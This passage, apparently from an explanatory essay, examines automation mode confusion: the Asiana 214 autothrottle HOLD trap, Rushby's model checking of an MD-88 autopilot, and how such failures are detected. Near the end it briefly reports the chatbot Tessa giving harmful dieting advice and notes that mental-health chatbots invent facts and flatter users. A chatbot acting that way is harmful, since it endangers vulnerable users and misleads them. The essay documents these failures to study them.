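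The automation did what its designers intended. Roger Cox, a senior investigator on the case, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to make a temporary change in engine power. With HOLD, the autothrottle gives up control when the pilot moves the levers. In *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), investigators explain that the pilot held two mistaken beliefs. He thought that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed after he had moved the levers by hand, and that it would always activate if the aircraft became dangerously slow. The autothrottle did have a feature that activated it at low speed, but the feature did not work in HOLD.

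Even a correct list of modes might not have been enough to predict the aircraft's behaviour. The cockpit had two switches for the *flight directors*, which display guidance to the pilots. The crew had switched each one off, but the two were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that kept the speed at 137 knots.

The NTSB placed most of the responsibility on the crew, for managing the descent badly, failing to monitor the speed and reacting late. It listed the complexity of the automatic controls, poor descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, and the crew's tiredness as contributing factors. According to GBH (2014), Asiana argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain the speed in HOLD. The NTSB recommended a simpler design and better training.

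#### Searching for surprises

Engineers can look for such traps before anyone flies. Rushby (2002) shows how in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, with an example from a NASA study in which airline crews flew an MD-88 airliner simulator.

The crew had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, and cancelled the instruction to stop at 5,000 feet because the new mode would level the aircraft there. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into a climbing mode, now with no altitude at which to stop. The only warning in the cockpit was that one small display had gone blank. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute and levelled off at about 5,500, where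 there might have been another aircraft in real traffic.

Rushby wrote two short descriptions of this situation, one of the autopilot's rules for changing mode and one of what a pilot might reasonably believe, which is that an autopilot told to level off will do so unless the pilot cancels the instruction. A program then checked every sequence of events for a point where the two descriptions differed. It found the simulator crew's mistake in about a quarter of a second.

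Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by hand and proposed a repair. Rushby checked that repair and then the corrections made to it.

| Version of the rules | Surprise that the search found |
|---|---|
| Original | Adjusting the climb near the chosen altitude cancels the levelling off |
| First repair | Telling the autopilot to hold its present altitude also cancels the later levelling off |
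| Second repair | Near the chosen altitude, pressing the button to cancel the levelling off doesn't cancel it |
| Third repair | None |

The last version could be in only seven states, and people had still missed a problem in an earlier one. Rushby also added a pilot who sometimes forgets what the autopilot is set to do. The search found no surprises when a light showed the setting and the pilot looked at it before every action.

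Such a search verifies the modes and the person together, but only for the beliefs that somebody writes down. Rushby's rules were also a simplified illustration, and he did not know how closely they matched a real MD-88. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied a similar method to a system with a human driver and found 52 mode changes that broke at least one rule about keeping the driver informed.

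A search of this kind would probably have found the trap in the 777, because "the autothrottle always protects the speed" is an easy belief to write down. But people knew about the trap before the crash, and that was not enough to remove it. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that a test pilot from the US aviation regulator was surprised in 2010 when a Boeing 787 slowed down in the same way. One of Asiana's own instructors had warned trainees, including the pilot of flight 214, that the feature had exceptions. In a column published by Informa Markets, a member of the NTSB's investigation describes a 777 captain who still misunderstood HOLD four years after the crash.

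The display light in Rushby's example also helps only if the pilot looks at it. On flight 214, the change to HOLD appeared on a display in front of the crew, but they were busy, and people monitor automatic systems less closely when they have a lot to do by hand. Designers who add a verified fallback mode to a robot or vehicle face the same problem, because the fallback may take over when the person in charge is too busy to notice.

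### How failures come to light

Investigators examine fatal airline crashes in great detail, but most mode confusion does not end in one. The NASA study had only 22 crews, each flying for about two hours, yet it recorded five cases of aircraft straying from their altitude. Accident reports alone would make such errors look far rarer than they are. They also don't show how many errors the automatic controls prevented, because there is no comparable fleet flying without them.

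No agency investigates chatbot failures the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. The public heard about Tessa's dieting advice because the person who received it worked as a consultant on eating disorders, recognised the danger and posted about it. The helpline volunteer who tested Tessa worried about people who would leave feeling misunderstood. They would appear in the records as short conversations. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review, published in August 2026, of 119 papers on harm from mental-health chatbots built on language models. The review listed 22 kinds of harm, but it remains unclear how often problems such as invented facts and flattery occur.

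Protecting users' privacy can also hide failures. Smart Reply's engineers could not read the emails it answered and saw only combined statistics, which Kannan and colleagues say made it harder to check the system's quality. If it had suggested that a user reply "I love you" to their manager, the statistics would have shown only that the user didn't tap the suggestion.
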